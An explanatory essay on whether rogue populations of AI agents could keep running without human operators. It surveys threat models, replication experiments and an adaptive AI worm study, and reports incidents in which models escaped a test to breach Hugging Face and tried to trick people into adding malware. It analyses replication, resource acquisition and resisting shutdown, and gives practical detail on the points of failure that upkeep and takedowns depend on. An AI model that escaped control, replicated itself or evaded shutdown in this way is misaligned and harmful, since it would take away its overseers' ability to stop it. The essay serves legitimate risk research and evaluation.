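# Could a rogue population of AI agents sustain itself without human operators?

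## What would it mean for AI agents to sustain themselves without operators?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as running code or using online services. An agent normally has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it, pays for it and repairs it. For several years, researchers who study AI risk have asked what would happen if copies of an agent ended up on machines that no developer or operator controlled, and kept running there. Such a group of copies is a rogue population.

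METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, gave the worry a testable form in 2023. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for four abilities: making money, turning money into computing power, installing the model and its software on new systems, and recognising when a strategy has failed and trying another. They deliberately left out escape, because copies of a model could also get loose if somebody leaked or stole it.

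So a sceptic can accept that AI agents might escape and still doubt that they could sustain themselves without operators. Software tends to stop working when nobody maintains it, and an agent also costs money to run.

### The parts of an agent, and who supplies them

An agent's most basic component is its model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. Anyone who has that file and suitable hardware can run the model. Running it to produce output is called inference, and this is an agent's main ongoing use of computing power. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The files can be too large for most household machines. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the file) and takes up more than a terabyte.

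A model's weights alone only turn text into more text. Before they can produce actions, someone has to add a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. In the agents that Kinniment and colleagues built, which are typical, the scaffold sends the model a prompt that describes a goal and the available actions. The model writes out its reasoning and names its next action. The scaffold carries out that action on a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one), adds the action and its result to the prompt, and sends the prompt back to the model for the next step.

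The model keeps nothing between these calls, so whatever an agent remembers is either in the growing prompt or in files that the scaffold saves. This is a weakness for any agent meant to run for months. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport explains that if such a loop runs long enough, it clutters the prompt until it confuses the model or exceeds the model's length limit. The common remedy is to hand each step to a second loop, which starts with a fresh prompt and returns only its result. This helps, but something still has to decide which notes to keep.

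An agent also needs accounts with a company that rents out servers, an email provider, a payment service and perhaps the company that hosts the model. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks agents by independence. At the lowest level, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment, and can easily end the agent by stopping the process or revoking its credentials. METR's test agents were at this level. They often failed to open accounts with web services, so for most tasks the researchers gave them working credentials, and in one case a debit card as well. When a fault in the browsing tool kept an agent from typing into a page, a human overseer scrolled the page for it.

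Those agents ran on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, so their failures are poor evidence about the models of 2026. The division of labour between the agents and humans is still relevant. People opened the accounts, made the payments and scrolled the page for the agents.

### Carrying the weights, or calling someone else's

A rogue agent can get its inference in two ways, and nearly everything about its upkeep depends on which one it uses.

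A weight-carrying replicator is an agent whose copies run their own model on hardware they have obtained. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, describe a version that either brings the weights along as it spreads or downloads them again from a public site. They argue that such a population would be hard to shut down because it has no central point to shut off. It would need continued access to machines with enough memory and processing power to run the model.

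Sceptics argue that AI models are too large to move around efficiently and would struggle to find enough computing power to operate independently, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Smaller models are easier to move and can run on more machines, but for now they are also the least able to sustain themselves. Zhou and Freeman found that models of 30 billion parameters and under could already complete many of the individual steps of replication, but made mistakes when they had to string the steps together.

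An API-dependent replicator copies only its scaffold, instructions and memory, and calls a company-hosted model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The agent has very little to move, can run on a cheap server, and can use a far stronger model than it could run itself. But it must pay for every call and keep an account in good standing with a company that has good reason to close it. If many copies depend on the same company, one decision there can stop them all. This is an example of a shared failure, a fault or outside change that stops many copies at once because they depend on the same thing.

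Mixed forms are easy to imagine. A copy might call a hosted model until its money runs out, then fall back on a small local one. Or it could rent a powerful server and run an open-weight model there, which would make it a weight-carrier that still depends on a server provider. For any mixed form, the useful question is who can cut off the inference.

### Escape, replication, persistence, consequence

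Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, tries to clarify terms such as "rogue AI", which are now in the news and have people misunderstanding each other. He distinguishes breaking in (gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system) from breaking out of containment, and says both have already happened. He still classes full escape as hypothetical, along with AI systems infiltrating an organisation as insiders.

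Distinguishing escape, replication, persistence and consequence is more useful for judging whether agents can sustain themselves. Escape means that an agent gets beyond the controls its operator set. Replication means that it makes a new working copy on another machine. Persistence means that one copy, or the population, keeps running over time. Consequence means that agents can still do something that matters to anybody. In the cases on record, some of these have happened without the others, though people often talk as if each led to the next.

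In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of an internal cybersecurity test, reached the internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. ITWeb's *AI breaks through to the other side* reports that OpenAI spotted the unusual activity and that Hugging Face's security team also identified and contained the attack. The models escaped, with real consequences for Hugging Face, but they did not persist. Sourbut uses the same attack as his running example and still places full escape in the future.

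Agents that still have an operator can also cause harm. In August 2026, Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reported that, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations, including attempts to trick people into adding malware to an open-source project. The institute was testing the models at the time and could have switched them off.

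The plainest example of a system that replicates but fails at the next step comes from Zhou and Freeman's own experiments. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes a test on a simplified network of eight emulated devices. GLM-5.2 completed the replication sequence on all eight devices in four of five trials, and on seven in the other. But it set up Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on each device instead of a copy of itself, because the devices could not hold GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout. Switching off that server would very probably stop the spread, since no other open-weight model in the tests could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

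A population of agents could also survive for years while running too slowly to matter much. In another of the experiments, a 26-billion-parameter model spread across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word, so a 400-word page would take more than twenty minutes. A population that slow might not last, though, because its copies would also be slow to repair themselves. Ordinary computer worms spread without any intelligence, but a population that relies on fixing its own problems has to stay competent enough to fix them.

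### A month of upkeep

Upkeep is the recurring work needed for persistence, and it consists of repair, adaptation, payment and replacement. Repair means restarting whatever has crashed, clearing whatever has filled up and restoring whatever has been corrupted. One of METR's twelve tasks in 2023 was the simplest repair, writing a script to restart the agent whenever its virtual machine restarts. Adaptation means responding to changes outside the agent. Qu and colleagues point out that platforms change their policies, APIs evolve, defenders respond and sources of income disappear. They also warn that an agent that modifies itself to keep up can damage behaviour that used to work. By their accounting, payment covers inference, outside tools, rented servers and storage, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. Replacement means making new copies after a takedown, which is the removal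 of copies by a host, a company, a security team or a state.

One agent in a hypothetical population of two hundred copies might run on a small rented server, depend on API access to a model, and cover its costs by doing small programming jobs for strangers.

On the third day the hosting company restarts the server for maintenance. If the start-up script works, the copy is running again within a minute. If the script has a mistake in it, the copy does not come back, and no operator gets an alert. On the eighth day log files fill the disk, and the scaffold can no longer save its notes. The copy keeps running, but it works from an out-of-date list and delivers the same job twice, which annoys a client. Deleting the logs takes seconds, but detecting that something is wrong is hard.

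On the twelfth day, the company that hosts the model retires the version that the scaffold calls, and every request returns an error. A human operator would have read the notice weeks earlier and changed one line. The copy has lost the model it would use to work out the repair, so it stays down unless it has an account with a second provider or made the change in advance. The same happens that morning to every other copy with the same scaffold.

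Suppose the copy did prepare. The annoyed client has withheld payment, so the copy is short of money when the server bill comes due on the nineteenth day. It can switch to a cheaper model and do worse work, or it can stop. On the twenty-sixth day somebody complains to the hosting company, which suspends the account and shuts the copy down for good. To replace it, one of the remaining 199 copies has to rent another server, install the scaffold, transfer whatever memory survives, and check that the new copy works.

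A copy that runs its own model weights on someone's television box would not have to pay a model company or cope with the company retiring its model. But the owner could unplug, update or replace the box, so more of the work of sustaining the population would be repair and replacement.

Handling any one of these incidents would not look impressive in a test of ability, but a copy would have to keep handling them. The imagined month includes four that a copy can survive by handling them properly (the restart, the full disk, the retired model, the short balance), which makes 48 in a year. If a copy handles each one correctly 99% of the time, and the failures are independent and fatal, it has about a 62% chance of surviving the year (0.99 to the power 48). At 95% reliability, the chance falls to about 9%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much small differences in reliability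 affect survival, even when nobody is trying to remove the copy.

### What would count as success

Most individual copies will not last, and they don't need to. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that treats each machine as disposable and survives as a lineage of copies. A population should therefore count as self-sustaining if it keeps operating for a year or more without any person repairing or funding it.

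The threshold is a year because a population could survive a month by luck. A year gives time for models to be retired, annual renewals to fall due, prices to change and defenders to organise. The population doesn't have to grow during that time, and it can shrink to a few dozen copies and recover. But files stored on a disk don't count as operating if nothing is running them, and if every copy stops and a person releases the agent again, the year starts again. Whether the surviving copies can do anything of consequence is a separate question.

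The words "no person" are hard to apply because people can help keep an agent running without being its operators. A technician at a hosting company who swaps a failed drive is helping every customer in the building, and nobody would call her the operator of a rogue agent. The same is true of the volunteers who maintain the open-source software under the scaffold, and of the owner of the television box who pays for its electricity. But an enthusiast who tops up the agent's account each month because he likes the idea of a free-living AI is an operator, even if he doesn't call himself one. Qu and colleagues discuss cases in between, such as developers who might release agents as an open-ended experiment, or who might share a wallet with them and take a cut of the earnings. They also mention online platforms through which agents can already hire people for physical jobs.

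Their definition of a self-sustaining agent rules out ongoing human participation in its operation, but its only condition on funding is that the agent have no "fixed human sponsor". A population living on gifts from a changing group of admirers would meet that condition and fail the stricter one-year standard. The hired repairer is the hardest case, since a person does the repairs but the population earned the money and chose whom to pay. One way to place such cases on the scale is to ask what happens when a given helper leaves. That helper was the operator if the population stops running, but if it finds a replacement, it was buying a service, much as a firm does.

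## What do the published threat models say such a population would need?

A threat model describes how a harm could come about and what it would take. Several published threat models cover agents that run without an operator. METR wrote one to design a test, a group of academics to warn about a new kind of software, a forecaster to imagine the next two years, and OpenAI to decide which dangers to check for before it releases a model. All of them include copying and some way of getting resources, but they give much less space to keeping a copy in working order.

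### METR's threshold

Kinniment and colleagues meant METR's four abilities (earning money, buying computing power, installing copies and changing a failing strategy) to mark the point where it becomes hard to put an upper bound on what a model could do. While a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer decides how many copies run and for how long. Once copies can support themselves elsewhere, anyone estimating the danger has to consider what thousands or millions of them could do with years of running time. They might spend their income on more copies or faster hardware, and possibly on training a stronger successor.

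For this reason, a model can meet the threshold without being able to steal its own weights. Proof that it can't would be no reassurance after a leak. Whoever obtained the weights could also fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) to make it better at surviving. The developer of an open-weight model has already published the weights, so there is nothing to steal.

METR deliberately made its twelve test tasks easier than replicating and adapting in messy, real-world conditions. The researchers were fairly confident that an agent capable of that could do most or all of the tasks, so failing them was good evidence that an agent lacked the ability, though passing them would have been little evidence that it had it. The 2023 agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often wrote a plausible plan and carried out many of its steps, but then failed to get past some difficulty.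 In a phishing test that took more than a hundred actions and targeted a consenting student, the agent researched a different person with the same name and used those details to personalise its email.

Kinniment and colleagues rated the phishing attack and fine-tuning a model to handle longer texts as nearly as hard as full replication, though they did not rank the four abilities. Both tasks are one-off projects. Upkeep appears in the restart script and, loosely, wherever an agent had to drop an approach that wasn't working. A run ended when the agent returned an answer or got stuck, so no agent had to depend on something it had set up a week earlier.

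A population with all four abilities could still die out if defenders removed its copies quickly. It could also survive without one of the abilities. For example, copies running on other people's television boxes would need no income.

### The self-sovereign agent

Payment and copying are at the centre of the account by Qu and colleagues, who define a "self-sovereign agent" by four properties:

- **Operational independence:** it carries out tasks without a person overseeing it in real time.
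- **Resource autonomy:** it obtains and spends enough money to keep itself going without a fixed sponsor.
- **Persistence:** it can move or copy itself between systems, so that no single actor can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability:** it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools to keep performing as conditions change.

In these threat models, "persistence" mostly means resisting shutdown. A population that nobody attacks would therefore count as persistent until shortly before it died out, even if its own bugs were slowly destroying it.

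Qu and colleagues arrange the properties into four levels, and each step up removes a way of stopping the agent. At level 1, the human sponsor can stop it at will. A level 2 agent controls its own money, for example in a cryptocurrency wallet, and earns at least as much as it spends. It still runs on one server or through one account, so the hosting company can stop it no matter how much money the agent has.

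At level 3, the agent rents more servers and passes its keys, memory and instructions to copies there. Shutting down one server no longer ends the lineage, which dies out only if takedowns outpace new copies or the conditions it depends on change. At level 4, the agent tries to adapt to such changes by rewriting its own strategies and code, testing each revision, and undoing those that make things worse. By then, no single company or authority controls it.

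The order of the levels is questionable because adaptation comes last, as though a population could keep copying itself for a long time before it needed to adapt. A level 3 population would be as vulnerable to its model being retired as the copies in the imagined month of upkeep. Repair has no property or level of its own, probably because Qu and colleagues expect a fresh copy to replace a broken one. That works well when a server is lost, but if the fault is in the scaffold, the new copy has it too.

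They argue that such agents are a near-term possibility, yet the obstacles they concede are serious:

- **Earning.** On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, a leading agent completed only 2.5% of the work to an acceptable standard. That result dates from 2025 and is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.
- **Measuring profit.** Benchmarks rarely count an agent's costs alongside its revenue. An agent can complete a job and still lose money on it.
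- **Reliability over long runs.** Agents build on their own earlier output, so a small early mistake can spread through everything that follows. The paper calls this a central technical bottleneck.
- **Changing itself safely.** How an agent can update its memory, prompts or strategies without side effects is still an open problem.

Qu and colleagues do not expect scaling alone to remove these barriers. Two of the four, reliability and safe self-modification, are problems of upkeep, so the paper gives sceptics reasonable grounds, for now, to doubt that such a population could sustain itself.

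Qu and colleagues reply to sceptics that an agent can earn enough by being profitable in some narrow kind of work, or for some of the time. They also argue that central control by cloud companies and governments affects how common such agents are but cannot rule them out. These are fair arguments that a self-sovereign agent could exist, but weaker arguments that it would last. An agent must still pay rent in unprofitable months, and a population that defenders keep small has less to fall back on when something goes wrong.

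Qu and colleagues expect the earliest versions to share their income with the developer, since that gives someone a reason to build them. In the simplest arrangement, the developer and all the copies share one wallet, so the developer can hinder the whole population by withdrawing the money. The versions people have most reason to build may therefore also give the developer a way to stop them, at least at first. Agents that already hold their own wallets are vulnerable in a different way, because most rely on a single source of income, typically issuing a joke cryptocurrency, and a change in one platform's rules could remove it.

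### Copying a few text files

Agents that carry their own model weights need a good deal of money and skill. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong from early 2026, describes a cheaper kind that might arrive sooner. The post focuses on agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that became very popular that winter. A small set of text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another. To copy itself, an agent has to move only those files, because anyone can download the rest of the scaffold and a company hosts the model. Even an agent with a megabyte of accumulated notes would move only about a millionth as much data as one carrying a 500-billion-parameter model, and the upload would take about a second on a slow home connection.

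In the post's harmless example, a woman tells her agent to copy itself to a rented server. While she sleeps, the agent uses her credentials to create the server, installs OpenClaw, transfers its files and starts the copy. Copying is easy here largely because she has already opened an account with the hosting company and arranged to pay. The new copy runs on her account, so closing the account would shut it down.

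Without its human operator, the agent would depend on more outside services than an agent that carries its own model weights. It needs a host and a model provider, and although free hosting might be enough for a while, the author expects it to need money over time. Hosting companies can stop it by closing its servers, model companies by refusing its calls, and financial services by cutting off its funds. Defenders may also be able to exploit security flaws in its framework. The author estimates that shutting it down could be anywhere from simple to very difficult, the hardest case being an agent on decentralised hosting that uses an open-weight model. But an agent that has to run such a model itself needs the same hardware as one that carries its own weights, and loses much of the advantage of being small.

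On upkeep, the post mainly proposes a test of whether an agent that has set itself up on a host can stay running and active for a week. A week is far short of a year, but the test would tell us more about persistence than any of METR's tasks. For the longer term, the author relies on natural selection. Copies add things to their own files, and the additions that help a copy survive and spread become more common, even if no copy understands why it survived. But selection requires survivors, so it can't help if one outside change stops every copy.

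A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* compared such agents to species that have many offspring and invest little in each. An agent with enough cryptocurrency to buy 500 million tokens of inference could give it all to one copy, or give 100 copies enough for 5 million tokens each. The commenter thought 100 copies were the better choice because current agents are bad at holding on to their money, and if somebody empties one wallet, 99 copies remain. This assumes, as the commenter acknowledged, that the same trick does not work on the other 99, but copies made from the same files are likely to fall for the same tricks.

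Another commenter, who ran an OpenClaw agent for research, doubted that it could do any of this. The commenter said that a competent agent needed an expensive frontier model, and that it was passive and kept stopping to ask for permission. They expected this to change within six to nine months, as open-weight models caught up with the then-current frontier models, because people can remove the safety training from a model whose weights they hold.

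The post's author put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20% for a similar reason. Open models were still poor at long tasks, so any such population would depend on a handful of companies that could intervene. Open-weight models have since improved. GLM-5.2's results in the replication tests suggest that this reason is getting weaker, though those tests were much shorter than a month of upkeep.

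A more practical objection was that agents still had trouble getting past the checks websites use to keep out bots, and so had trouble signing up for servers and model access. The same commenter predicted that a population that got past them would come to rely on the method it had found, and defenders could then block it. Someone else pointed out that adaptation is limited because an agent that calls a hosted model can rewrite its own prompts at any time but probably cannot retrain the model to any useful degree. The author accepted that the ability to mutate and spread does not guarantee success, since many evolutionary lineages go extinct. The author also credited RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, with first describing this kind of replicator.

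### A million rogue agents by 2027

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) is a fictional history in which agents overcome most of these obstacles. It is a variant of *AI 2027*, a scenario about very rapid AI progress. In Ånestrand's version, rogue agents begin to spread in mid-2026, after a developer releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model. Some people run the model carelessly, and others send copies out on purpose, usually with some cryptocurrency to start with. The population reaches about 100,000 in November 2026 and about a million in early 2027.

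In November, 70% of the agents aim to make money, 20% aim to wage cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals, and 3% are destructive. The cyberwarfare agents start with state resources and earn only part of what they need to keep running, so they would not meet the standard of a year without human funding. The money-making agents might meet it, because they are given starting capital only once and then buy their own computing power, although most also send part of their earnings to the people who launched them.

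Ånestrand's agents have the most trouble getting computing power. He expects their growth to reach a "saturation" point, and in a comment he put the ceiling at a few million copies, because a model that matches people at many tasks is too large to run in greater numbers. In his scenario, governments monitor computing and require cloud companies to check their customers' identities, but many agents get past the checks, some by paying or persuading people to help. Defenders go after the most harmful copies first, since removing every copy would mean shutting down most data centres.

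In the scenario, the population adapts largely by using better models that others develop. When the weights of a stronger model leak in early 2027, agents built on that model soon replace most of the existing population. This avoids the difficulty of self-improvement, because the agents can wait for developers to make better models. But it counts as adaptation only if the old agents install the new weights themselves, because people who release new agents that crowd out the old ones are restarting the population.

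The version of the scenario that Ånestrand posted gives population totals but no failure rates for the copies, so it illustrates what persistence might lead to but isn't evidence that persistence is achievable. Its start date has also passed, and according to Sourbut, full escape is still hypothetical.

### How OpenAI's frameworks treat it

OpenAI has treated the ability to survive independently as a danger worth watching since at least December 2023, when its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered it under a broad category called "model autonomy". The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split this category up. AI self-improvement became a "tracked" category, which means that OpenAI measures it before releasing a model and prepares safeguards. Autonomous replication and adaptation became a "research" category, for which OpenAI promises only to develop threat models and better tests.

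The definition changed too. OpenAI's version covers the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown and acquire resources, and to commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The model also has to do this without using abilities that OpenAI tracks under other headings, such as hacking. This definition is much harder to meet than METR's. A population that supported itself for ten years by writing software would not meet it, because it would not have caused severe harm. A population that lived on cybercrime would fall at least partly under OpenAI's cybersecurity heading.

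OpenAI said it demoted autonomous replication because the threat models were not yet mature enough. To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm has to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say which of these criteria autonomous replication fails. It may well be measurability, since the published accounts contain little detail about survival over time.

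Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that a policy of defending only against moves one can describe in detail is doomed, above all for autonomous replication. Waiting for a more mature threat model is indeed somewhat circular, because many of the missing details concern how long agents keep working and what makes them stop, and finding out requires running agents for a long time.

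OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It has three tiers for loss of control, which OpenAI calls exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. The top tier's examples include the ability to "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", alongside outperforming the world's leading experts on complex projects. The LessWrong post instead predicts that agents would start to spread at a much lower level of ability. If that is right, a company that looks for this ability only in superhuman models will start looking too late.

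eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its main framework, the Preparedness Framework, again after an unreleased model got into outside systems during internal cyber testing. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to classify its model Astra as a critical cybersecurity risk. The immediate pressure for a rewrite has come from what models can break into, rather than how long they could survive afterwards.

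### The jobs that each account leaves out

Repair gets the least attention of the four upkeep jobs. Perhaps the writers assume that an agent able to rent a server and earn an income can also restart a crashed program. That is reasonable for any one crash, but none of them estimates how many faults a copy would run into in a year, or what share it would have to fix.

| Account | Repair | Adaptation | Payment | Replacement |
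|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues | One task, a restart script | In the definition; tests only within single tasks | In the definition; no test of earning | Tests of setting up a model; nothing on takedowns |
| Qu and colleagues | Nothing separate; new copies take over | A cycle of changes and tests, which they concede is unreliable | Income against costs, with little evidence of profit | New copies against takedowns, with no measured rates |
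| *Personality Self-Replicators* | Nothing beyond a proposed week-long test | Edits to text files, and selection | Possible sources of income, with no budget | Easy copying, with no estimate of losses |
| Ånestrand | Nothing | Stronger models from outside | Assumes that agents earn enough | Population totals, with no loss rate |
| OpenAI | Only the word "survive" | Only the word "adaptation" | Acquiring resources, in the definition | Replicating and resisting shutdown, in the definition |

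## What have replication experiments shown, and what did they leave out?

Between March 2025 and October 2026, five research groups published experiments on whether AI agents can copy themselves to other machines. The agents became much better at this during that period. The researchers learned far less about whether agents can keep themselves running, because the longest runs lasted seven days and the researchers supplied the computers.

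### Testing the skills separately

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) started by testing the component skills of replication. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues) divides autonomous replication into four domains: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of wherever their owner keeps them, setting up a copy on new computers, and staying on those computers for long periods. It covers these domains with 86 tasks in 20 families.

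The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when the tasks were at their hardest. These scores are "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so they can be much higher than the success rate of a single attempt. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only 7% of them has a pass@10 of just over 50%. That success rate is good enough for some tasks, such as renting a server, where an agent that fails can usually try again. It is much less adequate for repair, where a botched attempt may leave nothing running to make the next one.

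AISI reported that the models consistently did well at obtaining computing, for example by navigating the websites of companies that rent it out. They struggled to set up copies and to keep lasting access to the machines. One task required an agent to put copies of itself on a network of machines, then tested whether a copy could do the same. Black and colleagues also found that models had trouble with identity checks and with setting up agents that would keep running reliably. Persistence was one of the weakest domains in early 2025.

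Scores have risen since. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a December 2025 report in which AISI measured replication ability at 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025. Gains in buying servers and copying files alone could raise a single percentage considerably, so we can't tell from this one whether persistence improved at the same pace. AISI had also warned that an agent might pass every component task and still fail to put the components together.

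### Making one complete copy

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University tested the whole sequence in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They put 32 models into the same scaffold and told each one to create a running copy of itself on another device. The agent had to transfer the weights and the scaffold, install any missing software, and start everything up. An attempt succeeded only if the copy's model and scaffold were both running and responding to requests, and the copy could keep running without the original.

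The group mainly chose open-weight models because a copy that calls a company's model depends on a server the agent cannot copy. This choice is sensible, but it means the results provide little evidence about self-replicating agents that rely on a company's API.

Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves at least once in ten trials. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. Ten trials are too few to estimate these rates precisely. Seven successes in ten, for example, are compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 90%. But the smaller model's single success is enough to prove that a model that can run on a personal computer can sometimes copy itself.

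The trials were short, with a limit of two hours for models above 70 billion parameters. The "other device" was a container, an isolated compartment on a physical server that the researchers controlled.

Pan and colleagues also tried target devices that lacked software, had restricted network access or had too little disk space, and some attempts still succeeded. This is evidence about repair, because an unattended copy would have to deal with missing software and full disks. But these agents ran into the faults while installing a copy, when they were already checking whether each step had worked. A copy that developed a fault three weeks later, in the middle of another job, would have to notice the fault before it could fix it.

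### Whose weights arrived

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research reported an 81% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6. In their main test, an agent had to gain control of a deliberately vulnerable test server, install a model and its scaffold on it, and get that model to answer requests.

In four out of five attempts, Claude installed a working copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose files the researchers had placed on the agent's machine. Claude couldn't copy itself, because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights and the agent reached it only through an API. The GPT models also installed Qwen, and only the Qwen models copied their own weights.

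| Agent's model | Weights it copied | Runs in which it refused | Working copies in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
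| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 1 of 26 | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 0 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

A population that Claude started in this way would therefore continue as Qwen agents, and the success rate on the same task would fall from 81% for Claude to 19% for the second generation. The drop was steeper in Anthropic's eight-device test, in which GLM-5.2 installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and no other open-weight model could manage without GLM-5.2's direction. Tom's Hardware reported that the other models had a way to ask a larger model for help but couldn't make meaningful use of it.

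Qwen3.6-27B's 33% matters more than Claude's 81% for whether a population of agents could sustain itself. Qwen made full copies of itself, and it runs on a single data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that usually runs these models), which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. Air and colleagues note that it is also small enough to run on high-end consumer hardware.

The table's success rates exclude refusals, which is reasonable for measuring ability. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also train the refusals away. But if nobody has done that, no copy is made when the model refuses. Counting refusals as failures lowers the success rate to 15% for GPT-5.4 and 7% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

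Claude copied another model rather than itself, but comparing the three versions of Claude is still informative because they all had to install the same files. Claude Opus 4 gained control of the server in all 36 of its runs but transferred the model files in only eight. Claude Opus 4.5 usually transferred the files, and it started the copied model in 26 runs but got an answer from it in only six. Claude Opus 4.6 started the model in 34 runs and got an answer in 29.

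The older versions took over the test server with little trouble. They failed at moving large files and getting newly installed software to work, which is ordinary technical work and fairly close to repair. Success at the last step rose from 23% to 85% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is some evidence against the sceptical view that maintenance will defeat these agents, since they improved most at the routine part of the job. A commentator in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* called the trajectory the new part of the study, and the step-by-step figures support that.

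### Copies of copies

A population has to keep replicating after its first copy. To test whether copies could do this, Air and colleagues saved the exact state of a server on which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had successfully installed itself, then started the next round from there. Excluding refusals, the success rate was 19% in the first round, 9% in the second and 6% in the third. Each round used a different target, so the decline does not necessarily mean that the copies were getting worse. Air and colleagues found that the copies mostly kept the original's abilities.

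If every copy had only one attempt, the chance of getting through all three rounds would be about one in a thousand. But a copy that keeps running can try again. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes. At an hour per attempt and a 6% success rate, a copy would need about 16 hours on average to replicate. Counting refusals, which made up 78% of the third-round runs, it would need about three days. These estimates generously assume an endless supply of equally weak servers and no lasting damage from failed attempts. Even so, they suggest that a low success rate per attempt would not necessarily stop a population whose copies can keep running for a few days.

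In most of these runs, the researchers' software launched the agent for each new round. When the copying agent also had to launch its successor, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did so in 1 of 16.

The most realistic demonstration used four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave one prompt to a Qwen3.6-27B agent on the first machine, then left it alone. It copied itself to the second machine and started an agent there with the same prompt. That agent did the same on the third machine, and so on. The researchers ended the chain after 2 hours and 41 minutes, while the last copy was still working.

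Air and colleagues had rented the four machines, made three of them vulnerable, and set up each machine so that the agent on it would find the next. At the prices they quote, renting the machines for that long would cost less than $30. An agent outside the experiment would have to find suitable machines without this help. They think that finding reachable, badly secured servers with the right chips is probably the main bottleneck. Each copy of the larger Qwen model also requires transferring about 119 gigabytes, which they list among the signs defenders could notice.

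Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), from the University of Toronto and several partners, let their agents run for much longer. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, they built a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another, around an open-weight model that fits on a single GPU. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. The network included servers, Windows machines and small internet-connected devices. On average, the worm reached 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. The copies went through 5.1 generations on average and seven at most.

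Most small devices can't run a capable model, so Guan and colleagues designed the worm to divide the work. When it takes over a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs the model there. Copies on weaker machines send their requests to one of these GPU machines. The worm can therefore run on hardware that could never support a replicator that carries its own model weights. However, losing one GPU machine could disable every copy that relies on it, unless those copies can find another. Guan and colleagues are right that no single machine keeps the whole worm going, but its survival depends on the number of GPU machines, which can be far smaller than the number of copies.

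The researchers call this kind of threat "self-sustaining", meaning that the worm gets its inference from the machines it takes over, so it needs no account with a model company and pays no rent. This takes care of payment, one of the four upkeep jobs, at least for as long as the machines' owners fail to notice. In the experiment, the researchers owned the machines, supplied all the computing and wanted the worm to run.

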